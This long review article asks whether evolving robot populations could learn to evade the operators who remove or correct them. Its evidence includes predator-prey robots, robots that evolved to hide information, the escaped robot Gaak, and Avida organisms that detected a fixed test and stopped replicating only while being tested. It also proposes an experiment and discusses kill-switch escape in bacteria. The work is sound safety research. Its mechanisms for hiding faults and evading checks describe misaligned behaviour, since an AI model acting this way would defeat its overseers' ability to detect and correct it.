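Bredeche and colleagues then ran mEDEA on up to 20 e-pucks, round robots about seven centimetres across, in a 2.8 by 2.3 metre arena. A camera system tracked the robots and gave them the direction and distance of the marker. The robots exchanged genomes over a wireless network, but only when the cameras showed they were close together. A generation lasted about 70 seconds, long enough for a robot to cross the arena and meet most of the others. Each robot accepted only the first 17 genomes it received, to keep selection working in such a small space.

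After 21 preliminary experiments, Bredeche and colleagues ran eight with similar settings, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes depending on the batteries. They describe one, with 19 robots, in detail. At first, between 14 and 18 robots were active and many went towards the marker. After about 400 seconds this pattern broke down, and the number of active robots fell to eight. It then climbed to all 19, most of them near the marker. At about 1,400 seconds a person moved the marker to the other end. The number of active robots dropped to 14 but soon recovered to 18 as the population followed the marker.

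Moving the marker was the operator's most visible act, and it affected the genomes. When the marker moved, populations that followed it temporarily lost active robots, while populations that ignored it were unaffected. Frequent moves might have selected for robots that relied less on the marker. That would not have been avoidance of the operator, because a robot could not escape the change by keeping away from the person. The robots could hardly have sensed a person either, since their infrared sensors detected obstacles only within a centimetre, and so unreliably that Bredeche and colleagues say they can be disregarded.

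Bredeche and colleagues automated another intervention. Any robot that had been inactive for five generations in a row restarted with a random genome, because small populations die out easily and restarting them by hand would have taken the supervisor a lot of time. These restarts happened mostly in the early generations. They could not select for avoiding intervention, because an inactive robot had no genome to lose, but they did limit how long it could stay inactive and available to genomes from passing robots.

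The detailed experiment had 19 robots because one had broken down in an earlier experiment and someone had removed it. The removal could not affect selection in the later run because that run started from new random genomes. Ending a run when the batteries ran low stopped every robot at the same time, so it gave none an advantage.

The trials were also short. In the two-type model, removing a fifth of the ordinary robots in each generation gave avoiders an advantage of about 10%. With that advantage, a single avoider among 20 robots would need about 30 generations for its descendants to make up half the population, provided they didn't die out first. At 70 seconds per generation, that is 35 minutes, roughly the length of a whole trial. The operator would also have to remove four robots every 70 seconds, and nobody in these experiments did anything like that.

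### How a task changes the pressure to survive

A population that evolves only to survive and spread is of limited use to its owner. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) added a task to mEDEA in a simulation of 100 robots. Each robot drove around collecting pucks for about 2,000 time steps, then stood still for 200 steps as an "egg" and received genomes from robots that drove past. Each genome came with a count of the pucks its robot had collected. The environment still determined which genomes reached an egg, but the egg was more likely to choose one with a higher count.

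The robots collected far more pucks than robots that chose genomes at random. They delivered genomes to eggs just as often, about 40 times per 1,000 steps, so the task had not made them worse at spreading their genomes. But driving around helps with both collecting pucks and spreading genomes, and Haasdijk and colleagues left cases where the two conflict for later research. They warned that a focus on the task could make robots neglect their batteries or stay out of communication range.

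With an operator present, a task would both favor and discourage avoidance. A robot that spends its time fleeing collects fewer pucks, so its genome is less likely to be chosen even when it reaches an egg. But a robot that someone holds for half its active life also collects fewer pucks and meets fewer eggs, so handling would reduce the spread of its genome more than it does under mEDEA alone. Which effect is larger would depend on how often the operator intervenes and how much time the robots spend escaping.

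The egg phase is a good time for the operator to intervene, because the robot is standing still and has finished broadcasting its old genome. If the operator inspected or repaired robots only during this phase, and put them back in the same place with their received genomes intact, selection would not favour robots that avoid the operator.

Fernández Pérez and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a genome, from picking at random to always taking the one with the best score, in 50 simulated robots over about 250 generations. Always taking the top-scoring genome worked best, particularly for collecting food. In conventional evolutionary algorithms, selection this strong can make a population too uniform too early. Here each robot chose only among the genomes it had encountered, which may have preserved enough variety across the population.

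They also changed what happens to isolated robots. Under mEDEA, a robot that meets no others during a generation loses its genome and stops. In their version, a robot's own genome remains among the candidates, so an isolated robot carries on with a mutated copy. This keeps robots from stalling, but it also reduces the penalty for hiding. A robot could spend many generations alone under a cupboard and come out with its genome's line intact. Strong selection for the task would counteract this, because a robot that had been hiding would probably have a poor score to send with its genome.

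Robots can also score survival directly. In *Improving Survivability in Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms through Explicit Relative Fitness* (Hart, Steyven and Paechter, 2015), each simulated robot scored itself on the energy it had gained and used, then compared its score with those of nearby robots. In one version, a robot with a below-average score did not broadcast. Above the average, the probability of broadcasting rose with the score and reached certainty at two standard deviations. In another version, a better score increased the robot's broadcast range. Both versions kept more robots active, and with more energy, than mEDEA did.

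This score counted only energy from food the robots found. If it also counted energy from a charger, a robot that someone had just recharged would broadcast more than its neighbours. Robots that often got themselves recharged would then spread their genomes, even if they were poor at finding food. An operator might welcome robots that come to be recharged, but would have selected them for depending on people.

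### Evolution with death and birth

In mEDEA, robots change genomes on a schedule, whereas the 50 real robots in *Robots as models of evolving systems* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2022) died and were reborn at irregular times. They drove on a light board about four metres square, where red, green and blue light stood for three kinds of food. An overhead camera located each robot, and a computer gradually dimmed the board beneath it, as if the robot were eating. The robot had to move towards brighter light or run out of food.

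Like most animals, these robots were diploid, meaning that they carried two copies of each gene. Each copy had a value *v* from 0 to 127 and a switch *s*, which was 1 if the copy was dominant and 0 if it was recessive. A robot's sensitivity to red light, for example, was

(*s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂) / (2 × 127).

The more sensitive a robot was to a colour, the faster it moved towards brighter areas of that colour. A robot with only recessive genes did not move, and died after five seconds unless a mutation made one of them dominant. A dead robot lost its genes and stayed where it was until two live robots had each given it half a genome. Wang and colleagues followed one robot that came back to life seven minutes after its death, with genes from two others, and died again at 31 and 50 minutes. Populations had the most trouble surviving when the light changed unpredictably.

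Wang and colleagues describe no person handling the robots during the runs. The camera and computer controlled the food, and the robots revived one another. The sensors that guided movement pointed down at the board, so the robots had no obvious way to detect someone approaching. But they did inherit differences in how quickly they left a darkening patch. If an operator had regularly dimmed part of the board before picking up the robots on it, selection could have favoured those that left fastest and so avoided being picked up. This would have been hard to distinguish from selection for finding food, which already favoured leaving dark patches.

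### Evolution inside each robot

An operator can interrupt real robots often without selecting for controllers that avoid interruption, if the controllers compete in simulation. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues gave each of nine robots a computer powerful enough to simulate the whole group. Each robot evolved its own population of 256 controllers in simulation and exchanged the best ones with the other robots. Every two minutes, it loaded its current best controller and drove with it.

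The task was to push a frisbee towards one end of an arena. Whenever the frisbee touched either end wall, the experimenters stopped the robots and put the frisbee back near the centre. They did this repeatedly over 20 runs of 16 minutes each. These pauses had no effect on which controllers spread, because the clock and the evolutionary process also stopped and all the scores came from simulation. Removing a robot permanently would have been different, because its population of controllers would have been lost, except for any copies that other robots had already taken.

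Controllers evolved in simulation may work less well on real robots. In the last two minutes of the runs, the real robots scored 0.085 on average, compared with 0.21 in simulation. However, the scores varied so much that Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in only two of the 20 runs.

Their controllers were also easier to inspect than neural networks. Each was a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that a person can read. One tree, which had spread to seven of the nine robots by the end of a run, had 134 parts. An automatic procedure reduced it to nine parts without changing what it did, and Jones and colleagues could then explain how it worked and improve it. An operator could search a tree like this for a branch that responded to people, although finding one would not show why it had evolved.

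### How much is left for the operator

The 2018 review of embodied evolution by Bredeche and colleagues lists tasks such as avoiding obstacles, foraging and surveillance, but none that involves a person handling or removing robots. Of two more recent studies, the 2026 ARIEL study removed robots only in simulation, and the 2025 paper on Pogobots describes a platform but does not test whether robots evolve to avoid human intervention.

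The review warns that robots that adapt on their own may develop in ways their users do not want, but it argues for restricting the process as little as possible so that the robots can keep learning. It also says that users cannot be expected to supervise the robots closely, and that close supervision may be impossible where autonomy is most useful. One suggestion is to let users guide evolution through feedback.

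In the experiments, operators placed robots at the start, moved a marker and stopped runs, which affected robots regardless of how they behaved towards people. If machines handled this routine work, the remaining interventions would more likely be responses to a particular robot doing something wrong. If that behaviour is heritable, selection can begin to favour traits that make the behaviour harder to notice or the robot harder to reach.

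## Has any evolved robot been shown to evade its operator?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by removing robots from an evolving population and measuring whether later generations avoided the person who removed them. Researchers have, however, evolved robots that escape a pursuer, conceal information from competitors or keep their batteries charged. A population would need similar abilities to avoid its operator, but in these experiments the threat came from other robots or an empty battery.

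### Escaping a predator

The closest evidence comes from *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, in which Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada evolved a population of predator robots against a population of prey robots. A predator and a prey robot met in a square pen 47 centimetres wide with high white walls. The predator had a narrow-angle camera and saw the prey as a black spot. The prey could drive twice as fast but had no camera. Its eight infrared sensors, six in front and two behind, detected another robot only from about a centimetre away.

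A trial ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 control steps, about 35 seconds. If the prey lasted *t* steps, the scores were

prey score = *t* / 500

predator score = 1 − *t* / 500

A computer averaged each controller's scores over several opponents, then bred the next generation from the best 20% of each population. The longer a prey robot avoided contact, the more likely the computer was to copy its genome.

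On the real robots, populations of 20 predators and 20 prey evolved for 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. In generation 13, the best prey drove quickly around the pen, but prey that drove too fast sometimes detected the predator too late to turn away. By generation 20, the best prey spun in place, waited for the slower predator and dodged when it came close. The predator then made a small circle and attacked again, until it happened to hit one of the prey's sides, where the wheels left no room for sensors. By generation 22, the prey raced along the walls, and predators that missed crashed because they had temporarily lost the ability to avoid walls.

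Floreano and Keller count three such runs on real robots and ten in simulation, and report that no strategy remained stable. Floreano and colleagues also tested the best simulated prey of each generation against the best predators of every generation. Later prey were not necessarily better, and some early strategies could defeat much later opponents. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, a related study, concludes that a robot can sometimes do better with a simple, easily changed strategy that suits its current opponent than with a complex one that works against many. Robots that evolved to avoid an operator might likewise adapt to one person's way of catching them, and be easy to catch again when that person changed technique.

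Escaping was also easy to evolve. In simulation, Floreano and colleagues tested more than four million variants of the prey controller against each of nine predators. Each of the 100 groups into which they sorted the variants contained several that went uncaught for the whole trial. In exploratory runs, the prey also exploited a fault in the predator's camera, which updated more slowly in dim light, until the experimenters hung a lamp over the pen. An operator who monitors robots by camera could face a similar problem if the robots evolved to spend time where the picture is poor.

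These robots were under much stronger selection to evade than an operator's robots would be. Every prey robot faced a predator in every trial and had no other task. In the two-type model of selection, this would mean that robots are removed often and lose almost nothing by avoiding removal. An operator's robots may run undisturbed for hours and have a task to perform. A person can also reach in from above, block off a corner or cut the power, while the predator could only drive around the same floor more slowly than the prey.

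Floreano and colleagues did not test whether the prey would dodge a human hand. Even if the prey did, this would not count as evading the operator, because they would have evolved the reaction in response to predators.

### Hiding a signal

Robots can also become harder to correct by giving the operator less information. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes robots that evolved to withhold information from one another. The experiment used a simulation that modelled the physics of real robots. Each robot had a camera with an all-round view, floor sensors and a ring that could glow blue. Groups of ten searched a three-metre-wide arena for food. The food and a poison source both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only on arrival, by the colour of the floor.

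A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once. Each generation contained 1,000 robots, and the 200 with the highest individual scores supplied the genomes for the next generation. Mitri and colleagues ran 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

At first, the robots emitted blue light at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, their light became concentrated around it, and other robots evolved to approach the light. The area around the food became crowded, so selection began to favour robots that stayed dark while feeding. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison.

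To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. If *p*₁ is the share of time that the food lay in the brightest quarter, *p*₂ the share for the next brightest, and so on, then the uncertainty about the food's direction is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄).

The information in the light is (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4. It is 0 if the light is unrelated to where the food is and 1 if the food is always in the quarter with the same rank. This value peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply. In a control experiment, the robots had to emit light at random throughout, so they could not evolve to hide it. From generation 23 onwards, their light contained significantly more information than that of the robots that could evolve to hide theirs.

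The information in the light never fell to zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never glowed near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots became less attracted to it, so glowing near food harmed a robot less. Selection against glowing near food therefore weakened as it became rarer.

An operator might not ease off in this way. Suppose each robot has a fault lamp that its evolving controller can switch on or off, and the operator replaces the program of every robot whose lamp is lit. A robot that lights its lamp would lose its program however rare lit lamps became, so selection would continue until almost no robot reported a fault. An engineer could prevent this by connecting the lamp to a fixed circuit outside the controller.

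The operator could also watch for signs that are harder to hide, such as where the robots gather. Mitri and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a mutation rate 100 times lower. The robots glowed near food a third less often, but more of them gathered there, and their light revealed about as much about the food's location as before. Robots that stayed away from the food to hide its location would not have been able to eat.

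### Running out of energy

Another series of experiments did remove a robot's controller from the evolving population when its energy ran out. These experiments used the Cyber Rodent, a wheeled robot that forages for batteries and exchanges genomes with other robots by infrared. *Biologically inspired embodied evolution of survival* (2005) scored robots on how many batteries they captured, but robots that mated often also spread more of their genes. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, by Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), robots did not share information about their performance. They could reproduce only by mating, and their chance of producing offspring depended on their energy at that moment. Elfwing and colleagues evolved controllers in simulation and transferred the results to two real robots.

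*Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) applied this method in 70 simulated runs of 1,000 generations each. Four robots shared an arena 2.5 metres wide, and each hosted 20 controllers that took turns driving it. The simulation removed any controller that ran out of energy. The robots' cameras could detect energy sources and other robots' green tail-lamps and red faces. Robots had to face each other to mate, so a robot that saw both a tail-lamp and an energy source could go for the energy or wait for the other robot to turn round.

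In 33 of the runs, most robots were foragers, which always went for the energy. In 28, most were trackers, which waited if they had enough energy, and in nine the population was a mixture. Elfwing and Doya varied the number of energy sources from four to 16 but found no effect on which strategy evolved. The same rules thus led some populations to follow a moving light and others to ignore it. As with the harmless marker, a single population's response to an operator's light would be weak evidence that the operator's actions had caused that response.

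These robots evolved to forage, as expected, because they were removed when their batteries ran out. They could prevent this only by finding energy, so avoiding people would not have helped. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more recent simulation in which agents also die of hunger or old age, and there is no operator.

### The robot that left the science centre

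News reports from 2002 describe a robot called Gaak that escaped from its operators. It was part of an exhibition at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, where predator and prey robots competed for energy in front of an audience. Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, reported that Gaak was already out of the arena when it escaped. According to The Age's *Robot on the run*, it needed minor repairs. Noel Sharkey, the professor who led the project, left it in a small makeshift paddock, and when he returned 15 minutes later it had forced its way out. It had travelled down an access slope and through the front door, and a visitor nearly drove over it at the entrance to the car park. The story had grown by the time of University of Oxford's *Escape of the Gaak*, in which the robot crosses the car park and reaches the M1 motorway.

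The exhibition planned to evolve its robots. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* explained that staff would periodically take out the two robots with the most energy and combine half the genes of each in a new program, which would replace that of the weakest robot. Since staff would take robots out to copy their genes, a robot that dodged the staff would have gained nothing and might have missed its chance to reproduce.

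The process had also had little time to work. The organisers expected it to take two years, but Gaak escaped less than three months after the exhibition opened. Sharkey told Higgens that the robots had learned a significant amount since March, but the reports mention no earlier attempts to evade people for Gaak to have learned from.

A simpler explanation is that Gaak kept driving until it came to a weak point in a makeshift fence. Sharkey could have tested this by putting Gaak back in the paddock many times, along with robots running random controllers, and comparing how often each got out. Even if Gaak had escaped more often, Sharkey would still have needed to show that escaping people had helped earlier robots spread their genes, or that Gaak had learned to escape people.

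### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare populations that differ only in what the operator's interventions do to their genomes. It could use 20 robots running mEDEA, in which each robot picks its next genome at random from those it has received. The robots would need to see the operator approaching, which the e-pucks in the earlier mEDEA experiment could not do. A camera like the one Elfwing and Doya simulated, which detects a tail-lamp from up to 1.5 metres away, would be enough if the operator wore a coloured lamp on one sleeve.

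In each generation, the operator would try to catch four robots chosen by lottery and give up on any that got away within ten seconds. The lottery stops the operator from choosing the robots that are easiest to catch. The time limit keeps the operator's persistence from strengthening selection. After removing a robot, the operator would put it back without a genome to keep the number of robots the same.

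The experiment needs four groups of populations. The last column of the table uses the two-type model. In this model, the operator again catches a fifth of the ordinary robots, and avoidance prevents half of these catches but reduces copying opportunities by 2%.

| Group | What happens | Fitness of avoiders relative to ordinary robots |
|---|---|---|
| Removal before copying | The operator wipes a caught robot at the start of the generation | 1.10 |
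| Removal after copying | The operator wipes a caught robot at the end, when it has finished broadcasting | 0.98 |
| Sham handling | The operator lifts a robot, pauses its program and clock, and puts it back in the same place | 0.98 |
| Random removal | A radio signal wipes robots chosen by lottery, while the lamp appears at unrelated times | 0.98 |

If robots came to avoid the lamp only in the first group, the experimenters could attribute this to the loss of copies. If they avoided it just as much after sham handling, the avoidance would need another cause, such as a general reaction to nearby objects. The random group shows the effect of removal that robots cannot predict, which might, for example, favour genomes that copy themselves early. To keep the comparison fair, each population in this group should lose as many robots per generation as a partner population in the first group.

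After evolution ended, the experimenters would turn off copying and mutation and test the evolved genomes one at a time. They could use the test Mitri and colleagues used to measure attraction to blue light. Mitri and colleagues placed a robot 35 centimetres from a light in each of two directions, let it move for ten time steps and recorded whether it had moved closer or further away. They calculated the response as approaches minus retreats, divided by the number of trials, so it ranged from −1 for a robot that always retreated to 1 for one that always approached.

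The experimenters should repeat this test with the lamp on the operator's sleeve, with the lamp on a stand, with a hand but no lamp, and with neither. They should then move the lamp to the other side of the room. A population that retreats from the lamp wherever it appears has evolved a response to the lamp. If the robots keep away from the operator's usual door even when nobody is there, they have evolved to avoid that place. Floreano and Keller warn that evolved robots may exploit quirks of their environment and perform much worse without them, so the experimenters should run some tests in a second room. The tests should otherwise resemble normal operation, because digital organisms in the program Avida evolved to stop replicating when researchers tested them.

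A single population would not be enough, because 8% of the sampled populations in the simulations with a harmless marker gathered away from it. Suppose 8% would also come to avoid a harmless operator. The chance that at least four of ten populations would do so is only about 0.6%, so four would be good evidence of selection. But if removal raised the true rate to 30%, at least four of the ten would avoid the operator only about a third of the time. With 30 populations, the experimenters could require at least seven, a result that would occur less than 1% of the time at the 8% rate and about 84% of the time at the 30% rate. In practice, they would have to estimate the baseline rate from control groups, which would require even more populations.

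Thirty populations in each of four groups would mean 120 runs. At 70 seconds per generation, 100 generations take almost two hours, so the runs would take about ten days without a break. An e-puck's battery would not last that long, so the robots would need a powered floor like the one in the first embodied evolution experiment. The three groups with an operator would require 36,000 attempts to catch a robot. A mechanical arm carrying the lamp could make these attempts more consistently than a person, but the experimenters would then need to check whether the robots also avoided people.

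Simulation would be cheaper and could show which settings are worth trying, but it could not replace the real robots. In the predator and prey experiments, simulated and real populations evolved similar strategies, but individual controllers from the simulation behaved differently when Floreano and colleagues loaded them into real robots.

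## What happened when other evolving populations were culled?

Nobody has run that experiment on robots, but people have long culled other evolving populations, removing members because of a trait or behaviour they showed. Researchers have done this to software and bacteria, and farmers to weeds. In each case, traits that protected their carriers from removal became common. Breeders who culled foxes for being wary of people, however, got tamer foxes.

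### Software that stopped replicating during a test

The closest parallel to a robot that avoids its operator comes from Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete. An article in Discover (2005) describes each organism as a string of commands that can produce tens of thousands of copies of itself within minutes. Avida supplies the organisms with numbers, and those that process the numbers in certain ways, such as adding two together, run their code faster and so replicate sooner.

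*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University. Ofria was studying how organisms evolve robustness to harmful mutations when mutations are frequent, and he tried to prevent them from simply replicating faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

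Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so the test didn't detect that they replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population.

Ofria responded by drawing the test numbers from the same random distribution as the numbers in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Certain tasks sped up replication, and organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

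The original test met all the conditions for selection to favour avoidance. Organisms differed in how they responded to numbers and passed these differences on. The fixed test numbers were a reliable cue. Deletion came before a mutant could copy itself, which corresponds to *g* = 0 in the two-type model. Stopping in response to the test numbers barely reduced fitness, provided those numbers rarely came up elsewhere.

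The stopping response probably spread in two steps. It did not itself make an organism replicate faster, but once a line had it, later mutations that sped up replication could pass the test undetected. The faster organisms then spread, carrying the stopping response with them. This would also explain why replication rates stayed constant for a while before they rose.

Random test numbers removed the cue, but an organism could still pass by chance. The system tested each mutant only once, and its unmutated descendants kept the advantage without another test. Suppose a mutant has a 50% chance of passing and its line then grows 10% faster per generation than the others. On average, the faster growth makes up for the risk of deletion within eight generations, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. Repeated tests would make passing by chance harder. An organism that performs a task half the time has about a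 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests, but one that performs it 5% of the time still has a 60% chance. An operator who inspects robots for a fault might similarly select for faults that occur rarely.

Tracking lines of descent meant that organisms had no separate test to detect or pass by luck. They could avoid deletion only by replicating no faster than their ancestors, which was what Ofria had wanted.

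This case is a published recollection, not a controlled study. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes for publication. They do not report how many of Ofria's populations evolved the stopping response or how many generations it took. A collection of surprising stories also cannot show how often culling has this effect. The two accounts differ slightly. In Discover, the organisms stop processing numbers during the test, and the article does not mention the later fixes. Either response would have hidden an improvement, because processing numbers sped up replication. Changing the test numbers reduced the problem, which gives Ofria's explanation some support.

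### A program that deleted the old and the faulty

Tierra, an earlier program, deleted digital organisms throughout its runs. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how they copied themselves within a shared block of memory. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted the organism at the top of a queue. New organisms joined at the bottom. An organism moved up a place when it caused an error and down a place when it successfully executed either of two difficult instructions.

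Ray reports no organism that evolved a way to evade the reaper. Making fewer errors would have delayed deletion, but the reaper was meant to remove faulty code. The organisms did evolve to copy themselves faster. The original organism had 80 instructions and took 839 processor steps to copy itself, while the smallest evolved one had 22 and took 146. An organism that copies itself quickly loses less when the reaper deletes it, just as a robot gains by broadcasting its genome before it is randomly removed.

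Tierra's organisms did evolve to evade one another. Some became parasites that used their neighbours' copying code, some of the neighbours evolved resistance, and parasites then evolved that could overcome it. Organisms could also exploit the system's rules. In one run, they received processor time in proportion to the memory they had claimed, and one with 36 instructions evolved to claim space for 72, which doubled its share. Ray discovered this by examining an organism from the end of a long run that had not been studied in detail. A trick for moving down the reaper's queue might therefore have gone unnoticed.

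### Bacteria that lose their kill switches

A kill switch in an engineered bacterium is a set of genes that kills the cell in response to a signal, such as a chemical. The switch is part of the genome, so it can mutate each time the cell divides. If a mutation breaks the switch, the cell survives the signal without having to detect it or move away.

Moe-Behrens, Davis and Haynes (2013), in *Preparing synthetic biology for the world*, compiled the lowest reported escape rates for kill switches and similar safeguards. Where any cells survived, the rates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. Only a few designs met the US National Institutes of Health's recommended limit of 1 in 100 million. Even at that limit, a litre of culture with 100 million cells per millilitre would have about 1,000 survivors.

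Adding a second copy of a switch helps less than it would if the copies failed independently. One design had an escape rate of 1 in a million with one copy and 1 in 100 million with two. Independent failures would have made the second rate 1 in a trillion. A cell can escape both copies at once if it becomes resistant to the toxin or loses something that both copies need.

Mutations that break a kill switch can also spread when nobody sends the signal. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that kill switches leak some toxin even when they are off, so cells that lose the switch grow better. This makes the population harder to kill, but it is not avoidance as defined earlier, because the mutation spreads by protecting cells from the leak rather than from the operator.

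A population can escape a kill switch within days of the operator triggering it. Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, gave mice 100 million gut bacteria engineered to cut up their own DNA when exposed to a certain chemical. The switch had four copies of the gene for the cutting enzyme and three different guides to direct it. In laboratory culture, it still killed efficiently after 28 days, or 224 generations. In mice that drank the chemical, the number of engineered bacteria in the droppings fell about 10,000-fold within a day. By 72 hours, it had nearly returned to the level in untreated mice, and the switch was broken in every colony tested.

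The killing probably helped produce the survivors. Damaged DNA triggers an emergency response in these bacteria that raises their mutation rate. The 10,000-fold drop occurred in a strain from which Rottinghaus and colleagues had removed key genes for this response. In a strain that still had those genes, the drop after a day was only about tenfold.

Competition from another strain prevented the rebound. Rottinghaus and colleagues gave other mice equal amounts of the kill-switch strain and a nearly identical strain without a working switch. After 48 hours of treatment, they could no longer detect the kill-switch strain in the droppings. The competitor apparently left the few survivors little room to multiply. But the chemical could not kill the competitor, so this method would not work for an operator who wanted to eliminate the whole population.

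Other designs make the switch harder to lose. The Wyss Institute's *kill switches for engineered microbes gone rogue* describes bacteria that produce a lethal amount of toxin if they lose a genetic memory element linked to the switch. The switches still worked after about 140 cell divisions. *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* describes a toxin gene that overlaps a gene the cell needs for growth, so some mutations that would disable the toxin also harm the cell. A 2025 design in *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* had an escape rate below 1 in 10 billion in the laboratory, but an estimated 1 in 10 million after the bacteria passed through mice.

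These figures are only roughly comparable, because researchers do not measure escape in a standard way, as *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* points out. The commentary *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* warns that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or guarantee. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* adds that a switch that depends on a single gene will almost certainly fail in a population large enough to treat a field.

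### Weeds that look like rice

Farmers have culled weeds for far longer than laboratories have culled bacteria. *Weed genomics* lists hand-weeding, tillage and herbicides among the control measures that weeds escape. Weeds can escape hand-weeding by looking like the crop, which biologists call Vavilovian mimicry after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

Barnyard grass is a common weed in rice paddies. People who weed a young paddy by hand pull up the barnyard grass they recognize, but may leave seedlings that resemble rice. In 2019, Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues compared rice-like and ordinary barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*. The rice-like plants had more upright shoots, which made their seedlings look like rice. Ye and colleagues estimated that these plants evolved from ordinary barnyard grass about 1,000 years ago, and found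 signs of selection in parts of the genome containing genes related to plant shape. Barnyard grass is an annual, so the change took at most about 1,000 generations.

This evidence is historical, with no unweeded paddies for comparison, and upright shoots might also help a plant compete for light in a dense crop. But the resemblance at the seedling stage fits the idea that hand weeding selected for it.

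A weed that looks like rice can avoid being pulled without detecting the person weeding, unlike a robot that speeds up under a shadow. A permanent feature could also make an operator overlook a robot. For example, if an operator removed robots that drove in circles, selection could favour faulty robots that drove in straight lines.

The method of removal also affects what evolves. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, a study of 737 samples of barnyard grasses and millets from 16 rice-producing countries, found several mutations that make the grasses resistant to herbicides. Looking like rice would not protect a plant from a herbicide that kills barnyard grass but spares rice.

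People can select for opposite traits in closely related plants. At least two species of barnyard grass became cereal crops, known as barnyard millets. Being easy to recognise helps a plant when farmers save its seed and sow it the following year.

### Foxes that evolved to accept people

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia to breed foxes that tolerated people. Lyudmila Trut, who ran it after Belyaev's death, described the first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment started with 130 foxes, mostly from a fur farm. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The breeders scored the foxes at about seven months and let only the tamest reproduce, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

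The most sociable foxes, which Trut called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70 to 80% by the time Trut wrote. The foxes received no training and had little contact with people. Trut and colleagues moved some newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive females. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against people.

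A second population provides the strongest evidence that the outcome depended on the direction of selection. From about 1970, the same institute bred foxes for aggression towards people, and they became more aggressive. The two populations were the same species and lived in similar conditions, but the breeders favoured opposite responses to a human hand.

The experiment began with farmed foxes rather than wild ones. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), by Kathryn Lord and colleagues, traces the founders' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some genetic variation for tameness was therefore probably already common. The paper mainly disputes the claim that selection for tameness also produced traits such as floppy ears, and its criticism does not affect the finding that the foxes'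 behaviour changed.

Selection can thus favour either avoiding people or approaching them, depending on the consequences people attach to avoidance. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between avoidance and fitness was positive in Ofria's first test, because organisms that stopped replicating during the test could later replicate faster without being deleted. It was negative among the foxes that Belyaev bred for tameness, because a fox that kept away from the experimenter's hand was unlikely to have pups.

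### What applies to robots

The culled populations differed greatly from the small robot collectives that researchers have studied:

| Population | Size | Time per generation | What controlled copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida organisms | Billions on 200 computers | Minutes or less | The organisms copied themselves |
| Gut bacteria with a kill switch | 100 million given to each mouse | About three hours in culture | The cells divided |
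| Barnyard grass | Whole fields | A year | The plants shed seed |
| Farm foxes | 130 founders | A year | Breeders chose the parents |
| E-puck robots running mEDEA | Up to 20 | 70 seconds | The robots exchanged genomes |

Population size matters most when the necessary mutation is rare. If a kill switch breaks in 1 in 100 million cells, a population of 100 million has about a 63% chance of containing at least one survivor. Suppose 20 robots have a stop routine in their genomes, and each receives a new copy every 70 seconds. At the same mutation rate, the first broken routine would appear after about 11 years on average. If mutation broke the routine in 1 in 1,000 copies, the first would appear after about an hour. Experimenters often use high mutation rates in robots, so a small collective is not necessarily safe.

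Robots also have short enough generations to evolve quickly. The fox experiment took 20 years to reach its twentieth generation, while the e-pucks would need 23 minutes. However, Discover describes an Avida experiment that ran for 16,000 generations and was repeated 50 times. A single run of that length would take the e-pucks almost 13 days. Even then, 20 robots would produce far fewer mutants than a large digital population.

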